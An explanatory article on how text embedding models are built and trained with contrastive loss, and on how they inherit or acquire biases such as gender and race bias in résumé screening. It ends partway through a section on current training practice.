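# Text embedding models: how they are trained for retrieval and clustering, and the biases they inherit

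## What a text embedding model is and how it differs from a generative model

A text embedding model turns a text, such as a search query, a product listing or a long report, into a list of numbers called a vector. This vector is the text's embedding. The list has the same length for every text, and developers train the model to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so that a computer can compare texts by arithmetic. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, similarly define an embedding as a fixed-size vector that encodes the meaning of a text of any length.

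Modi (2026), in *Simplify AI retrieval with embedding generation using Microsoft-Embedding-1*, gives the example of a shopper who searches for "something to wear on a rainy hike" when the listing says "lightweight waterproof jacket". The two phrases have no word in common, so a search for matching words misses the jacket. A good embedding model gives the phrases similar vectors, so a search that compares vectors can find it.

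### From a text to one vector

Most current embedding models start out as language models of the kind behind chatbots, and both kinds of model begin processing text in the same way. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. The vectors then pass through a transformer, a neural network with many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens, so that "bank" ends up with one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan". Each layer outputs one vector per token, called a hidden state.

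A text of nine tokens therefore leaves the last layer as nine vectors, but a search system needs one. Pooling combines them into a single vector, most simply by averaging them. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process for a small open model from Google. Each token has a vector of 512 numbers, which goes through 24 layers. The model averages the results over all tokens, converts the average into 768 numbers with one matrix multiplication, and scales the resulting vector to length 1. The output has 768 numbers whether the input has nine tokens or eight thousand.

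Other designs keep only one hidden state. Models in the older BERT family often use the state of a special marker at the start of the text. Models made from chatbot-style language models often use the state of the last token, because each token in those models attends only to the tokens before it, and so only the last token's state draws on the whole text. When Google made EmbeddingGemma 2 from its generative model Gemma 4, it let attention run in both directions.

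Pooling compresses a text drastically. A résumé's topic, tone and spelling, along with the applicant's name, are all encoded in the same few hundred numbers, with no labels to show which numbers encode which feature.

### Cosine similarity and k-means

The usual score for how alike two texts are is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them. For a query vector **q** and a document vector **d** it is

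cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|)

The dot product **q** · **d** multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Each length, |**q**| or |**d**|, is the square root of the sum of that vector's squared numbers. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model produced vectors of only three numbers and gave the shopper's query the vector (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. The table compares this vector with invented vectors for three documents.

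| Document | Vector | Dot product with the query | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing for a waterproof jacket | (6, 2, 3) | 12 + 2 + 6 = 20 | 7 | 20 / 21 = 0.95 |
| Guide to trails in wet weather | (1, 4, 8) | 2 + 4 + 16 = 22 | 9 | 22 / 27 = 0.81 |
| Recipe for lentil soup | (1, 2, −2) | 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 | 3 | 0 / 9 = 0 |

The jacket ranks first, the trail guide second and the soup last. The guide has the largest dot product only because its vector is long, and dividing by the lengths removes that effect. The division is unnecessary for models that scale every vector to length 1, such as EmbeddingGemma 2.

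The same vectors can also be used to sort documents into groups without a query. The standard method, k-means, requires only the number of groups. It places that many centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until nothing changes. For example, if we scale the three documents' vectors to length 1 and start two centres on the guide and the soup, the jacket joins the guide (their cosine is 0.60, against 0.19 for jacket and soup), and the next round changes nothing. If the centres start on the jacket and the guide instead, the soup joins the jacket and the procedure gets stuck there, so software usually tries several starts. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so anything that distorts the similarities also distorts the groups.

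### What a generative model does instead

A generative model uses the last hidden state to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 passes. An embedding model processes the text in one pass.

The two kinds of model are also trained differently. A generative model learns by predicting the next token in a huge body of text. To make an embedding model, developers usually start with a generative model and add contrastive training, which raises the similarity of paired texts and lowers that of unpaired ones. The same architecture can do both jobs, and GritLM-7B was trained for both at once. It is one of the three models that Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*.

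Generative models can do most of what embedding models do, but they cost more and run more slowly. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared ten generative models and 26 embedding models on the same 37 tasks. The best generative model scored 77.6 out of 100 and the best embedding model scored 77.2. Running all the tasks once cost $154 with that generative model and 11 cents with that embedding model. On identical hardware, the generative models that the researchers could run processed tokens between 2.5 and 736 times more slowly. Generative models were clearly better at finding documents (64.5 against 56.0), but the collections held at most 415 documents, few enough to fit into a prompt. Embedding models were better at classification, where they had labelled examples that the generative models did not get.

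Bias is harder to see in an embedding model's output than in a generative model's. A chatbot asked to compare two candidates for a job writes sentences. It may give reasons, hedge, or decline to answer, and if one of the reasons is a stereotype, a reader can point to it. An embedding model given the same two résumés and the job description returns three vectors, from which software computes similarity scores of, say, 0.81 for one candidate and 0.79 for the other. The model gives no explanation and cannot decline, since it returns a vector for any text. A reader can't tell from the 0.79 whether the candidate would have scored 0.81 under a different name. To find out, somebody has to change the name and run the model again.

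Small differences in scores can also do damage. Wilson and Caliskan found that résumés from the same occupation as a job description scored on average only 0.0437 higher than résumés from other occupations. If a name shifted the score by 0.01, that shift would be equal to almost a quarter of this gap.

Bias is harder to see in an embedding model than in a chatbot, but the difference is one of degree. It is about as hard to see in a chatbot that returns only a ranked list. Bloomberg's reporters, whose work Wilson and Caliskan describe, had to test OpenAI's GPT models repeatedly before they could show that the models rarely ranked Black women first for software engineering jobs. For a researcher with access to the model, embeddings are easier to study because they take little compute and the vectors can be inspected directly, and Wilson and Caliskan were able to make more than three million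 comparisons.

Employers may be using systems that no one has tested this way. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, point out that few laws require audits of hiring software, and GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* reports that companies do not have to disclose biases in their results.

### Why search systems embed documents in advance

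A company with ten million documents cannot run a transformer over all of them each time an employee types a question. Instead, it can use an embedding model to convert every document to a vector once, ahead of time, and store the vectors in an index. When a query arrives, the system embeds only the query and looks for the nearest stored vectors. An embedding model used this way is called a dense retriever.

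Vectors from two different models are generally not comparable, so changing models requires embedding the whole collection again. Vendors now design models to avoid this. Cohere's *Embed 5*, a commercial family from September 2026, has an expensive and a cheap model that share one vector space, so a customer can index with the first and query with the second. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) describes models that add support for images of documents but keep the previous version's text embeddings unchanged, so old indexes still work. Reusing an index also preserves any bias in its vectors.

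Because the model embeds a document before anyone has asked a question, it cannot leave out details that will turn out to be irrelevant. A résumé's vector has to work for a search for accountants as well as a search for people who live in Leeds, so it may contain traces of the name and home town even when an employer is looking for an accountant.

A reranker instead takes the query and a document together as one input and returns a single score for how well they match. Attention runs between the words of both, so what counts in the document can depend on the query. These scores can't be computed in advance, so the model must run on every candidate document for each new query. Search systems therefore often use a dense retriever to fetch a shortlist of perhaps a hundred documents and a reranker to put them in order.

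How much the second stage helps depends on the queries. El Assadi and colleagues had a generative model rerank the whole shortlist at once. This raised a strong embedding model's score from 22.3 to 35.1 out of 100 on BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that take reasoning to answer. On BEIR, a benchmark of more ordinary searches, the embedding model scored 63.1 alone, but the best combination with a reranker scored 60.3. Oldridge reports that reranking improves accuracy and that AI agents use fewer tokens when they search with a reranker. A reranker cannot recover a document that the retriever left off the shortlist.

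Some recent models offer a compromise called late interaction, which keeps one vector for every token and compares the query's token vectors with the document's. Modi reports that this added nearly 6 points for Microsoft's model on a benchmark of visually complex documents. The vectors for a single page can take up to 2.5 megabytes, although the model can shrink that to 8 kilobytes, which lowers the score by about 3.4 points. One vector per text is still standard, and most research on bias covers models of that kind.

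### Where the models are in use

Search is the oldest use of embedding models, over web pages, product catalogues, legal texts or a company's own files. A newer use is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system embeds a user's question, fetches the passages with the nearest vectors and adds them to the prompt of a generative model, which writes the answer. Zhang and colleagues note that this gives a chatbot up-to-date knowledge without changing its parameters. Many people who read these answers have never heard of embedding models. They see the answer, and perhaps the passages it cites, but not those that ranked too low to reach the prompt.

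Companies and researchers also use embeddings to group documents by theme, to find duplicates and to feed classifiers. Candidate screening has drawn most of the attention to bias. It is a form of search in which the job description is the query, the résumés are the documents, and a recruiter looks at the résumés with the highest cosine similarity. Wilson and Caliskan simulated this with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and the models favoured White-associated names in most tests.

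The newest models handle more than text. Microsoft Embedding 1 (November 2026) and EmbeddingGemma 2 (October 2026) both place text and images in one vector space, and EmbeddingGemma 2 also accepts audio and video. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) presents a family of models built on Alibaba's generative model Qwen3.5 and trained on 51 million query-target pairs. The code, the finished models and, unusually, the training data are public.

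Some writers call the larger models "massive text embedding models". The phrase comes from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, or MTEB, a collection of tests that Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues assembled from 58 datasets in 112 languages (*MTEB*, 2022). "Massive" there describes the benchmark, and the 33 models they tested included GloVe, which is little more than a table of word vectors. Wilson and Caliskan then applied the phrase to large language models with extra training for tasks such as search and clustering, and press coverage of their study repeated it. The label is no longer a good guide to size, since the text part of EmbeddingGemma 2 has 271 million parameters, while each of the models Wilson and Caliskan tested has about seven billion.

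### Bias, inherited and acquired

A similarity score is biased when a feature of the text that should not matter for the task systematically shifts it. The feature can be social, but it can also be something like the position of information in the text. For example, a manual may score lower for a question if the paragraph that answers it is on the last page instead of the first. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) reports that all eight models it tested gave too much weight to the beginning of a text.

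Which information a model should ignore depends on the task. Gender is relevant to a search for women's running shoes but not to a search for an accountant, so gender information in a vector does not by itself make a score biased. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) found substantial gender information in the vectors of all nine models tested, and some of that information remained after the researchers deleted gendered words from the biographies. This makes biased scores possible, but whether they occur depends on how the rest of the system uses the vectors.

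An embedding model can acquire a bias during pretraining or during contrastive training. Developers make the model from an existing language model, called its backbone, which learned to predict words from a body of text called the pretraining corpus. An inherited bias is one that the backbone learned from this corpus and that contrastive training did not remove. Suppose "nurse" mostly appears near "she" in the corpus, and the backbone learns that association. If contrastive training doesn't remove it, the embedding model scores a nursing vacancy as closer to Emily's résumé than to an otherwise identical one from Michael.

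An acquired bias enters during contrastive training. Suppose developers pair each question on a help forum with the answer that users accepted. If users mostly accepted answers in polished English, the training rewards polish as well as correctness, and the finished model scores correct answers in clumsy English too low, even if the backbone had no such tendency. A model can also acquire a bias from a teacher model. EmbeddingGemma 2, for example, learned partly by imitating the vectors of a larger Google model, Gemini Embedding 2. Any bias it copied this way is acquired, even if the larger model inherited it from its own corpus.

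A biased score alone is not enough to determine which of these happened. Two models might both give Emily 0.81 and Michael 0.79, one because of its backbone, the other because its training pairs came from past choices of recruiters who mostly hired women as nurses. Both stages of training change the same parameters, and the model computes the vector using their final values. But the remedy depends on the source of the bias. Cleaner training pairs would help with the second model and might do nothing for the first.

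Researchers usually have to rely on experiments and indirect evidence to work out which biases in the scores come from the pretraining corpus and which ones developers put in afterwards, because outsiders can rarely read the training data. Wilson and Caliskan had to use a public corpus to estimate how often a name occurs in the corpus behind their models, because the French company Mistral keeps that corpus private. Xie notes that companies such as Google, Amazon and NVIDIA do not release the full data from the later training stage either.

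## What contrastive training rewards and what that predicts about bias

Even when the text pairs used to train an embedding model are private, outsiders usually know its loss function. This function measures the model's error on each training example, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that error. Zhang and colleagues present InfoNCE as the field's standard loss function. It is simple enough that one can work out on paper which scores a perfectly trained model would give. Those scores show which biases the text pairs would put into a model, and they give some idea of which biases in the backbone would survive training.

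### The InfoNCE loss

The loss dates from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), who tried it on speech, images, text and simulated 3D environments. In the version for text search, each training example has a query, one positive document and n negatives. The loss is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the query's cosine similarity to the positive, and s₁ to sₙ are its cosine similarities to the n negatives. The temperature, τ (tau), is a positive number that divides every similarity. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power, and log is the natural logarithm.

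The fraction in square brackets is the probability the model assigns to the positive when picking the matching document out of all n + 1. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

The table gives the probabilities at three temperatures for a query whose positive has a cosine of 0.80 and whose two negatives have cosines of 0.70 and 0.30.

| | Cosine | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.05 | Temperature 0.02 |
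|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.80 | 0.398 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Close negative | 0.70 | 0.360 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
| Distant negative | 0.30 | 0.242 | 0.00004 | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| Loss | | 0.921 | 0.127 | 0.007 |

At temperature 1 the three probabilities are not far apart, because cosines differ by 2 at most. Dividing by 0.05 turns the positive's lead of 0.10 into a lead of 2, and exp(2) is about 7.4, so the positive is about 7.4 times as probable as the close negative. At 0.02 the same lead makes it about 148 times as probable. A small temperature also increases the loss when a negative scores higher than the positive. If the positive scored 0.70 and the close negative 0.80, the loss would be 2.13 at temperature 0.05 and 5.01 at 0.02.

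### Why the push falls on the closest negative

The gradient of the loss is how much the loss changes per unit change in each similarity, and training moves each similarity in the direction that lowers the loss. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) gives the gradient as −(1 − p⁺)/τ for the positive, where p⁺ is the positive's probability, and as pᵢ/τ for a negative with probability pᵢ.

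In the example at temperature 0.05, the gradient is −2.385 for the positive, 2.384 for the close negative and 0.0008 for the distant one. Training therefore pulls the positive towards the query and pushes the close negative away almost as hard, but it pushes the distant negative about 3,000 times less than the close one. At temperature 1, it would push the close negative only 1.5 times as hard as the distant one.

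Wang and Liu also trained image models at the two extremes of temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, only the closest negative counts, and a model trained this way learned nothing useful. As the temperature grows without limit, the loss pushes all negatives away equally, and the models did much worse than with the ordinary loss. Restricting the push to the closest negatives made them competitive again. Contrastive training evidently depends on hard negatives, which is why developers make an effort to find them.

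### Negatives from the same batch

The model has to embed every negative, and this takes computing time. Developers therefore reuse documents that the model is embedding anyway. They process the training pairs in batches, and each query's negatives are the positives of the other queries in its batch. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, give the loss for a batch of B pairs as

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

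where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of query i and the positive document of query j. For a batch of 1,000 pairs the model embeds 2,000 texts. These yield a million similarities, of which 1,000 belong to true pairs and 999,000 serve as negatives.

Nobody checks whether these in-batch negatives really fail to match. If a batch contains two adverts for accountants, each with a suitable résumé, the loss treats the second résumé as a wrong answer to the first advert. That résumé is also likely to be the wrong answer most similar to the advert, so it receives most of the penalty. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes a trade-off in which lowering the temperature separates texts better but penalizes such false negatives more heavily.

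### Alignment and uniformity

In *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, Wang and Isola (2020) analyze the loss for models that scale every vector to length 1, which places all the vectors on the surface of a sphere. As the number of negatives grows, the loss minus the logarithm of that number approaches the sum of two terms. The first term is smallest when the two texts in every positive pair have identical vectors, which they call perfect alignment. The second is smallest when the vectors of all texts are spread evenly over the sphere, which they call perfect uniformity.

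With a finite set of training texts, a model can't both give matching texts identical vectors and cover the sphere evenly, because a finite number of points can't cover a sphere evenly. The temperature influences the compromise that training reaches between these two goals. In Wang and Liu's experiments, a model trained at a temperature of 0.07 spread photographs more evenly over the sphere, while one trained at 0.2 kept photographs of the same kind of object clustered.

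Wang and Isola tested whether the two properties account for what the loss does. They defined a measure for each (the average distance between positives, and how crowded the sphere is) and trained models on these measures alone. These models performed as well as or better than models trained with the contrastive loss.

Alignment and uniformity affect bias in opposite ways. Alignment removes whatever differs between the two texts of a positive pair, while uniformity preserves whatever helps to separate unrelated texts, which can include a name or a dialect as well as a topic.

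### The scores of a perfectly trained model

Van den Oord and colleagues derived the scores that minimize the loss. Let p(d | q) be the probability that the training data pair query q with document d, and let p(d) be the overall frequency of document d. In-batch negatives roughly follow p(d), since a document that is the positive for many queries also often appears as a negative for others.

Suppose somebody draws one document from p(d | q) and n documents from p(d), and shuffles them. How likely is it that document i is the positive? If it is, the probability of drawing exactly these documents is p(dᵢ | q) multiplied by p(dⱼ) for every other document j. Comparing this with the same product for each of the other candidates gives

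P(i is the positive) = p(dᵢ | q) ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ p(dⱼ) / Σₖ [ p(dₖ | q) ∏ⱼ≠ₖ p(dⱼ) ]

where ∏ stands for a product, as Σ does for a sum. Dividing the top and the bottom by the product of all the p(dⱼ) leaves

P(i is the positive) = r(dᵢ) / Σₖ r(dₖ), where r(d) = p(d | q) / p(d)

The model's own probability has the same form, with exp(s/τ) in the place of r. The average loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so exp(s/τ) has to be proportional to r. Taking logarithms,

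s(q, d) / τ = log [ p(d | q) / p(d) ] + c(q)

The log on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the query and the document. It is 0 if the two occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. The number of negatives no longer appears in the equation.

The last term, c(q), is the same for every document but can differ between queries. *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) states the result in this form and shows that no other scores reach the minimum. The term doesn't affect the ranking of résumés for one advert, but because of it, a match that scores 0.81 for one advert is not necessarily better than a match that scores 0.79 for another. Some developers also run the loss in the opposite direction, so that the model has to pick the right query for a document. *Weighted Point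 Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) shows that the term is then constant across queries as well as documents.

Van den Oord and colleagues also interpreted the loss as a way to maximise mutual information, which is the average PMI over all pairs. This interpretation is less well supported than the formula for the best scores, which does not depend on it. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that InfoNCE is not a consistent estimator of mutual information. A corrected version is, but it did not produce better representations.

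### The same result for word vectors

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, had found nearly the same formula in 2014. They studied word2vec, a program that learns one vector for each word from raw text. It takes pairs of a word and a nearby word, called the context, and contrasts each pair with k contexts drawn at random. Levy and Goldberg wrote down the part of the training objective that concerns a single pair, set its derivative to zero and solved for the dot product of the two vectors:

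**w** · **c** = PMI(w, c) − log k

If "she" appears near "nurse" eight times as often as it would by chance, and k is 5, the ideal dot product is log 8 − log 5, or 0.47.

The pairs in word2vec come straight from the corpus, so training rewards the model for capturing any association between words in the corpus. This largely explains why word vectors reproduce stereotypes. For a text embedding model, developers choose the pairs separately. Zhang and colleagues list pairs such as titles with articles, questions with answers, and social media posts with comments. The PMI in the formula for embedding models is the PMI in these pairs, which may differ from the associations in the pretraining corpus. The formula therefore describes acquired bias directly but inherited bias only indirectly.

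### A toy case of acquired bias

An invented example shows how large an acquired bias could be. Suppose a developer trains a model, with the temperature set to 0.02, on job adverts that are each paired with the résumé of the person hired. Half of all the résumés contain male cues, such as a first name, and the other half contain female cues. Among the résumés paired with engineering adverts, male cues are four times as common as female cues.

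| | Share of all résumés | Share of résumés paired with engineering adverts | Ratio | Log of the ratio | Effect on the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male cues | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.470 | +0.0094 |
| Female cues | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.916 | −0.0183 |

The model that minimizes the loss has a gap of 0.02 × log 4, or 0.028, between the two groups. This is almost two thirds of the 0.0437 that separated right from wrong occupations in Wilson and Caliskan's study, though the comparison is rough because the models in that study may have used a different temperature. At temperature 0.05, the gap would be 0.069.

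The gap depends on how résumés and adverts are paired, so a shortage of women in the data would not produce it alone. If male cues appeared in 80% of all résumés and in 80% of those paired with engineering adverts, both ratios would be 1 and the gap would be zero.

By Bayes' rule, p(d | q)/p(d) equals p(q | d)/p(q), so the ratio also measures how much more likely an engineering advert becomes once one has read the résumé, which lists qualifications as well as giving cues to gender. Suppose that employers hired equally qualified men and women equally often, and that most engineers are men only because more men have engineering degrees. A perfectly trained model would then give the same score to two résumés with the same degree, whatever the names. Changing only the name would change that model's score only if the training data paired equally qualified men and women with engineering adverts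 at different rates.

If they do, better training makes the bias worse. Li and colleagues show that ranking documents by p(d | q)/p(d) is the best possible way to put positives ahead of randomly drawn documents, and that a model's ranking approaches this one as its loss approaches the minimum. A model with the full gap of 0.028 would therefore score higher than a fairer model on any test set drawn from the same hiring records.

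### The argument for inheritance

The formula depends only on the statistics of the training pairs, so a model at the optimum would score texts like those in the pairs the same way whatever backbone it started from. The formula doesn't apply to other kinds of text, where the model's scores may still reflect biases inherited from the backbone.

Suppose a backbone gives every résumé with female cues an extra 0.01 of similarity to nursing adverts. Contrastive training can correct this only where it changes the loss. If all the candidates for an advert have female cues, the extra 0.01 multiplies every term in the InfoNCE fraction by the same factor, exp(0.01/τ). The factor cancels and the loss stays the same, so training on these candidates does not push the model to remove the association. Neither does training on pairs unrelated to nursing, such as those about volcanoes or tax forms.

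Even if the candidates differ in gender, the association affects the loss mainly when a negative scores almost as high as the right document. In the earlier example at temperature 0.05, adding 0.01 to the close negative's score raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.153, while adding it to the distant negative's score raises the loss by less than 0.00001. A small bias can easily persist through training if the right document usually scores far above the negatives.

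Contrastive training often changes the backbone relatively little, which is another reason to expect embedding models to inherit its biases. Xiao (2026), in *Contrastive Sentence Representation Learning*, reports that generative models for text and images become good embedding models with far less contrastive training than CLIP-style models need, which learn from pairs of images and captions without starting from a generative model. Xiao concludes that generative pretraining already builds in much of the required alignment and that contrastive training activates it. Xiao studied abilities and did not test whether biases also carry over. But a short phase of training seems unlikely to keep the useful associations between words and drop the stereotyped ones, since nothing in the loss distinguishes them.

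The loss often does not determine whether a model keeps a feature. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) consider texts or images made up of several independent, evenly distributed features. They prove that, for each feature, there is a model that encodes it and reaches the minimum loss, and another that discards it and reaches the same minimum. In such cases, the starting point of training may well determine whether the feature stays.

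But Robinson and colleagues also prove that any model at the minimum loss discards a feature that the query always shares with the positive and all the negatives. If every batch contained résumés from one gender only, for example, the vectors of men's and women's résumés would have the same distribution over the sphere. This follows from uniformity, because the best arrangement spreads each batch over the whole sphere, so neither gender can have a region of its own. A shared feature would thus survive only if training fell short of the minimum.

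In practice, training does fall short, because it uses a finite number of batches and starts from parameters that already work fairly well. The inheritance argument therefore depends on training being incomplete. It predicts that inherited bias will be strongest for features that rarely distinguish the correct match from a close alternative in the training pairs. Because all texts share the same parameters, training on texts about volcanoes can still accidentally shift an association about nurses, and theory does not predict in which direction.

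### Two objections

Some pairs do carry information about the feature in question, although the argument so far has assumed they don't. If developers train on sentences paired with their translations, the two texts in a positive pair have the same meaning but are in different languages. The loss then rewards the model for ignoring language, so training can remove an inherited preference for, say, English documents without anyone intending it.

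von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove a general version of this. They divide the features of an item into content, which is always the same in both halves of a positive pair, and style, which can change. Under some conditions on how the data arise, a model that aligns the pairs perfectly and otherwise spreads its vectors as widely as possible encodes all of the content and none of the style. In one of their experiments on computer-drawn objects, the positives were two versions of the same picture. When the versions differed in colour, the model lost most of the information about the object's hue (the vectors explained 10% of its variation). When they differed only in how the researchers had cropped the picture, the vectors explained 87%.

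By the same reasoning, a developer could teach the model to ignore names by pairing each résumé with a copy under another name. Ordinary training pairs don't teach the model to ignore such features. A post and the comment below it often come from the same community, so they may share a dialect or a political outlook as well as a topic, and the loss rewards the model for encoding any feature that the pairs reliably share.

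The objection is also weaker when style and content are related. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this with artificial data. They measured how much of the variation in content and style another program could recover from the vectors.

| How the researchers generated the data | Content recovered | Style recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Style independent of content, and always different between positives | 100% | 7% |
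| Style independent of content, and different 75% of the time | 100% | 6% |
| As above, with correlations among the content features and among the style features | 98% | 37% |
| As above, with style also depending on content | 99% | 80% |

In the last row, the program could recover most of the style even though training had rewarded the model for ignoring it, because content alone is a good predictor of style. Occupation similarly helps predict gender. A model could learn to ignore every name and still produce vectors from which one can guess an applicant's gender, since nursing experience makes it more likely that the applicant is a woman.

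The other objection is that contrastive training may make a model more sensitive to social features than its backbone was, because names help tell documents apart. For the question "When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?", a biography of another physicist is a close negative, and the name distinguishes it from the positive. Training on thousands of such pairs rewards a model for encoding names prominently.

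Van den Oord and colleagues found a parallel in speech. They trained a model to pick the true continuation of a recording from among other snippets, called negatives, and then tested how well a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from what the model had learned. With the same loss and the same recordings, the classifier was right 57.3% of the time when the negatives came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6% of the time when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. The likely explanation is that with a mixture of speakers the voice alone often reveals the right answer, so the model can succeed while learning less about the sounds.

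A model can be sensitive to names without being biased, since it could tell "Emily" from "Michael" and still place both at the same distance from every job advert. But if the backbone already associates Emily with nursing, encoding the name more strongly gives that association more influence on the score. Even without such an association, a name that takes up more of a vector of length 1 leaves less for the qualifications, so a group whose names the model encodes more strongly could score lower on every advert.

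Both objections are sound, but they support opposite conclusions, so we can't tell from theory whether contrastive training in general weakens or strengthens what the backbone learned. For a given feature, the effect should in theory depend on whether positives differ in that feature and whether it separates positives from their closest negatives in the training data.

### Where real models depart from the ideal

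The formula for the best scores assumes unlimited data, but in a real training set most queries have one positive, and almost all pairs of a query and a document never occur. The estimated PMI of such a pair is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, as Levy and Goldberg note for pairs of words. A useful model can't give every unseen pair that score, so it has to estimate the score of a new résumé from résumés with similar features. This is also how a pattern in the records of some men and women affects the score of a person who appears in none of them.

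Cosine similarity adds another restriction, because it must lie between −1 and 1, while PMI is unbounded. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) notes that cosine still works better in practice than the dot product, which is also unbounded, and infers that a model can learn good representations without learning PMI. That is a good reason not to take the formula too literally. At low temperatures, however, the limits matter little. With a temperature of 0.02, s/τ can range from −50 to 50. Even if a document is one of 100 million equally common ones and is paired with only one query in the data, its PMI with that query is just 18.4. The gap of 0.028 in the toy example is also well within cosine's range.

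The number of dimensions matters more. Uesaka and colleagues consider a table of the ideal scores for N queries and N documents. Vectors of d numbers, with a constant added to every score, can reproduce the table exactly only if its rank (roughly, the number of independent patterns in it) is at most d + 1. A table for millions of texts may have a far higher rank. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) derives a similar limit for rankings. The pattern of which documents are relevant to which queries determines a minimum number of dimensions, and no model with fewer can rank the relevant documents first for every query.

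Li and colleagues are more optimistic. They show that the error depends on the patterns that don't fit into the vectors, and is small if a few strong patterns account for most of the table. If all the texts fell into K clear-cut topics, K dimensions would be enough. Levy and Goldberg measured the effect of the number of dimensions for word vectors trained on Wikipedia with k = 1. Word2vec's objective was 31.4% from its best possible value with 100 dimensions and 7.4% from it with 1,000.

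When an embedding has too few dimensions to capture every pattern, the best approximation keeps the strongest ones and loses the weaker ones. It could therefore keep a link between gender and occupation that appears in many of the pairs, and lose the details that make one applicant an exception. Levy and Goldberg add that the word2vec objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones. If the same is true of text pairs, scores for common names should be closer to the ideal than scores for rare names, whatever that ideal is.

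The remaining problem is shortcut learning. A shortcut is an easily detected feature that predicts the right answer well enough during training that the model relies on it and neglects more relevant features that are harder to detect. Robinson and colleagues demonstrated this by training 33 models with different settings on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Models with a lower loss were better at representing colour, the easiest feature, and worse at representing shape and texture. With a lower temperature or harder negatives, the models learned shape and texture better and colour worse. These were small image models, so text models may not behave the same way, although the loss is the same.

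A first name in a résumé is about as easy to detect as colour in a picture, but it is much harder to determine whether five years of work on bridges qualify somebody for a vacancy. In the version of the toy case where employers hire fairly, 80% of engineers are men only because more men have the degree. A model that takes full account of qualifications then has no gap between two equally qualified applicants, while one that has learned to use only the name has the full gap of 0.028. Real models presumably lie in between, so even training pairs from fair employers can produce a model that ranks Michael above an equally qualified Emily.

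## How current models are trained for retrieval and clustering

How much bias a model inherits or acquires depends on practical choices, such as which texts developers pair and where they find negative examples. Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding models are a useful example because *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the steps from backbone to release. The models have 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and anyone can download them.

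### Why a generative model's hidden states compare texts poorly

These models are built on Qwen3, a family of generative language models. Pooling such a model's hidden states and comparing them by cosine similarity without further training would give poor results, mainly because pretraining adapts the last layer to predicting the next token. For example, "The capital of France is" and "They spent their honeymoon in" can both continue with "Paris", so their last tokens may have similar hidden states even though the texts are largely unrelated.

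Hidden states also tend to share a large common component. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of the hidden state with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A component shared by every hidden state adds a fixed amount to each token's score regardless of context. This amount differs between tokens, so it can encode that "the" is more common than "zebra". The shared component doesn't harm prediction, but it makes the hidden states of all texts similar. Suppose two unrelated texts have hidden states of length 1 at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding a vector of length 3 at right angles to both gives a dot product of 9 and lengths of √10, which raises the cosine to 0.9. Contrastive training removes most of this component because it pushes the embeddings of unrelated texts apart.

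Another problem is the attention mask, which stops tokens in a generative model from drawing on later ones. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (Moreira, Ak et al., 2026) explains that during pretraining this keeps the model from using the tokens it has to predict. But it also means that "bank" gets the same vector in "The bank where we moored the boat" and "The bank where we opened an account", because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later.

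### Changing the mask, the pooling and the input

Many developers remove the mask before contrastive training, as Google did for EmbeddingGemma 2, and then average the hidden states. *Giga-Embeddings* (Kolodin, Krasnoperov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach for a family of Russian-built models from August 2026. Moreira and colleagues report that removing the mask substantially improved their models, which search images of document pages.

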